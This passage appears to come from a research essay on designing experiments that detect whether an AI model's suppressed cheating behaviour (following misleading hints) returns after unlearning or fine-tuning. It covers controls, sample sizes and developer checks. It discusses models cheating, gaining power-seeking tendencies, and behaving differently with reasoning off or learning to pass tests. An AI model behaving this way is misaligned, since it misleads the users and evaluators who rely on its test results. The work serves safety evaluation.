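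### Controls

#### A model that never had B

The reference model should go through all four combinations too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that its cheating rates were 2%, 4%, 6% and 18%. Its joint effect would be 10 points, so only 3 of the original 13 would depend on the model's history of cheating. The other 10 would still matter to a customer, but they would not be a return of old behaviour.

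Adding a model that still cheats would be useful, because it would show how high the cheating rate can go after the same training. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) used both comparisons for models that control robots, retraining a skill in a model that had lost it, in one that had never learned it and in one that still had it.

#### An update that unlearns nothing

Any sizeable change to the weights might disturb the suppression of B. To check this, researchers can train another copy on the retain set alone, then scale the weight change to the same length as the one that unlearning made. They can also test a random change of that length, since training on the retain set can itself bring back unlearned material. If cheating rises as much after either change as after unlearning A, the removal of A isn't what caused the rise.

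Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used a similar control for fine-tuning. To measure the effect of training on harmful medical advice, Kaplan compared the resulting models with models trained on correct answers to the same questions, not with the original models. Training on correct answers may also have had an effect. After this training, one model's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 87% to 79%, although a test with 35 requests was too small to establish that the fall was real.

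#### Linked and unlinked tasks

Testing only one choice of A and C could easily give a misleading answer. If B is cheating, virology is an A with no obvious link to it. A habit that had replaced cheating, such as warning the user that a hint looks wrong, would be a linked A. For C, short multiple-choice quizzes would be linked to cheating, and mathematics with full worked solutions would be unlinked. Researchers could also compute the gradient alignment of each pair beforehand and record which combinations they expect to raise cheating.

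Huu-Tien and colleagues found that the choice of C affects whether unlearned knowledge returns. Their models had unlearned hazardous material in both biology and cybersecurity. Fine-tuning on material related to one subject brought back knowledge of the other, while fine-tuning on unrelated material did not. However, encyclopaedia text restored hazardous biology knowledge in two of the models that McKinney and colleagues tested, so researchers cannot assume that a C is harmless because its topic is different.

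With two choices of A, two of C and one control update, the table grows to four rows and three columns. Running each of the twelve combinations five times on both the formerly cheating model and the reference model would produce 120 models to test, which is practical with small open models.

#### Repeated runs

Thousands of answers from one training run cannot show whether another run would give the same result. If, for example, the joint effect varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, five complete repeats would give a standard error of 1.8 points, however many questions each model answered.

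Some repeats should also change the order in which the model first learned A and B. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes copies of a small Llama model that went through different training sequences and then unlearned one wording of a harmful answer. The earlier training sequence affected whether another wording of that answer also became less likely.

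Kaplan found that an unchanged model's results could differ by up to about 3 points between servers, so all the copies should run on the same one. Each copy should also answer the questions twice, because the difference between its two sets of answers shows how much change to expect from chance alone.

#### General ability

If unlearning A damages a model so badly that it writes nonsense, the model will not cheat either. Training on mathematics might then repair the model, and the cheating would return along with its other abilities. The damage would lower the cheating rate measured after unlearning alone and so inflate the joint effect. Researchers should therefore report each copy's accuracy on questions without hints, and treat a rise in cheating with suspicion if that accuracy has recovered at the same time.

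Damage to a model can also hide the return of a suppressed behaviour. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained several unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The version that had unlearned with RMU regained 27 points of accuracy on the unlearned material, while versions whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little. *Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model may resist relearning only because it has become bad at learning anything. It trained one defence to keep an updated model close to a second copy that had not received the update. Relearning was low, but the model learned new tasks less well than it did with no defence. When the second copy received the same update, relearning was about as low and learning new tasks did not suffer. A test for reactivation should therefore confirm that every copy trained on C actually learned C.

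#### What counts as cheating

An intervention can raise an output without recovering the suppressed behaviour. In the small networks of *Hidden not Deleted*, one intervention raised the output for a suppressed feature, but that output was even higher when a different feature was present instead. The equivalent check for cheating is to ask the same questions without hints. If the model now picks the same wrong options without them, it is making mistakes rather than following hints.

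Researchers should run the test with step-by-step reasoning both on and off. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and tested whether the model would take more resources or power than its task needed. With reasoning off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 points less often than a copy trained on correct advice, but with reasoning on, the difference was about 1 point. A model could pass a test for cheating with reasoning on, then cheat when a customer turns reasoning off to save money.

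### How many answers the test needs

Small changes in rare behaviours take many questions to detect. If two versions cheat at rates p₁ and p₂, the number of questions each must answer is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 2% to 4%,

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,140

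*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, automates this kind of calculation. The joint effect depends on four rates, so the random errors of all four add up. Detecting the 13-point effect in the invented table would take about 130 questions per version. If the last rate were 10% instead of 21%, the joint effect would be 2 points, and detecting it would take about 4,000 questions per version.

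Existing tests are smaller than this. In the cheating experiment by He and colleagues, the rate in each run was based on about 110 questions. With that many questions, a single run would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6% only if the rate reached about 18%.

These figures assume that the questions are independent. Six rewordings of one question are not, because a model that cheats on one will probably cheat on the others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage was three times what the simple formula gave. That is the same loss of precision as having about a ninth as many questions.

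Researchers can recover some precision by giving every version the same questions and comparing the answers question by question. In an example by Miller, this reduces the variance by a third. If the model answers without reasoning first, researchers can also remove the randomness of sampling by measuring the probability of the hinted option directly.

A model that scores zero on a test may still fail occasionally. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) explains how to calculate an exact confidence interval for the rate of harmful outputs. If a model never cheats in 100 independent answers, the 95% interval runs from zero to 3.6%. The zeros that Hahm and colleagues reported rule out even less, because they came from ten questions asked ten times each, so the answers were not all independent. For much rarer failures, ordinary sampling becomes impractical. In *Weighted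 Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) repeatedly shift samples towards partly written answers that look likely to end in the failure, and correct for this when they estimate its probability.

### What developers can do now

Without waiting for the full experiment, developers can keep a test for every behaviour they have suppressed and run all the tests after each update, including updates that seem unrelated. Each behaviour needs its own score because an average can hide changes. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found that a model's average over seven kinds of behaviour stayed the same while two of the seven clearly shifted.

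The developer should compare each new version with both the previous version and the model just after suppression. If five updates each raised the cheating rate by one percentage point, each increase might be too small to detect, but together they would take the rate from 2% to 7%. The developer should also keep the test questions out of all training data, since a model could otherwise learn to pass the test without changing its behaviour elsewhere.

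Running many tests produces false alarms. With 40 suppressed behaviours and a 5% significance threshold, about two would appear to have changed after each update even if none had. Statistical corrections reduce these false alarms but make it easier to miss a real return. When a result looks suspicious, repeating the test with new questions is often better.

In the invented example, testing only the released model would miss most of the problem, because the model cheats only 4% of the time until somebody trains it on C. Before release, a developer can also fine-tune copies on several typical customer tasks and test those copies. Li and colleagues already use short fine-tuning trials to choose between versions of an unlearned model, but they measure how well it learns new tasks and don't check for old behaviours.

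If a behaviour returns, a developer who still controls the weights can reapply a stored weight change, as McKinney and colleagues did for hazardous knowledge. To stop cheating, this would have to be the change that suppressed cheating, not the one that removed virology knowledge.

Nobody appears to have tried this repair on a habit such as cheating. The stored change was calculated for the old weights, so it may fit less well after long fine-tuning, and it could damage what the customer's model has just learned. The developer would have to retest A, B and C after the repair. The developer can't do any of this once people have downloaded the weights and are training the model themselves.
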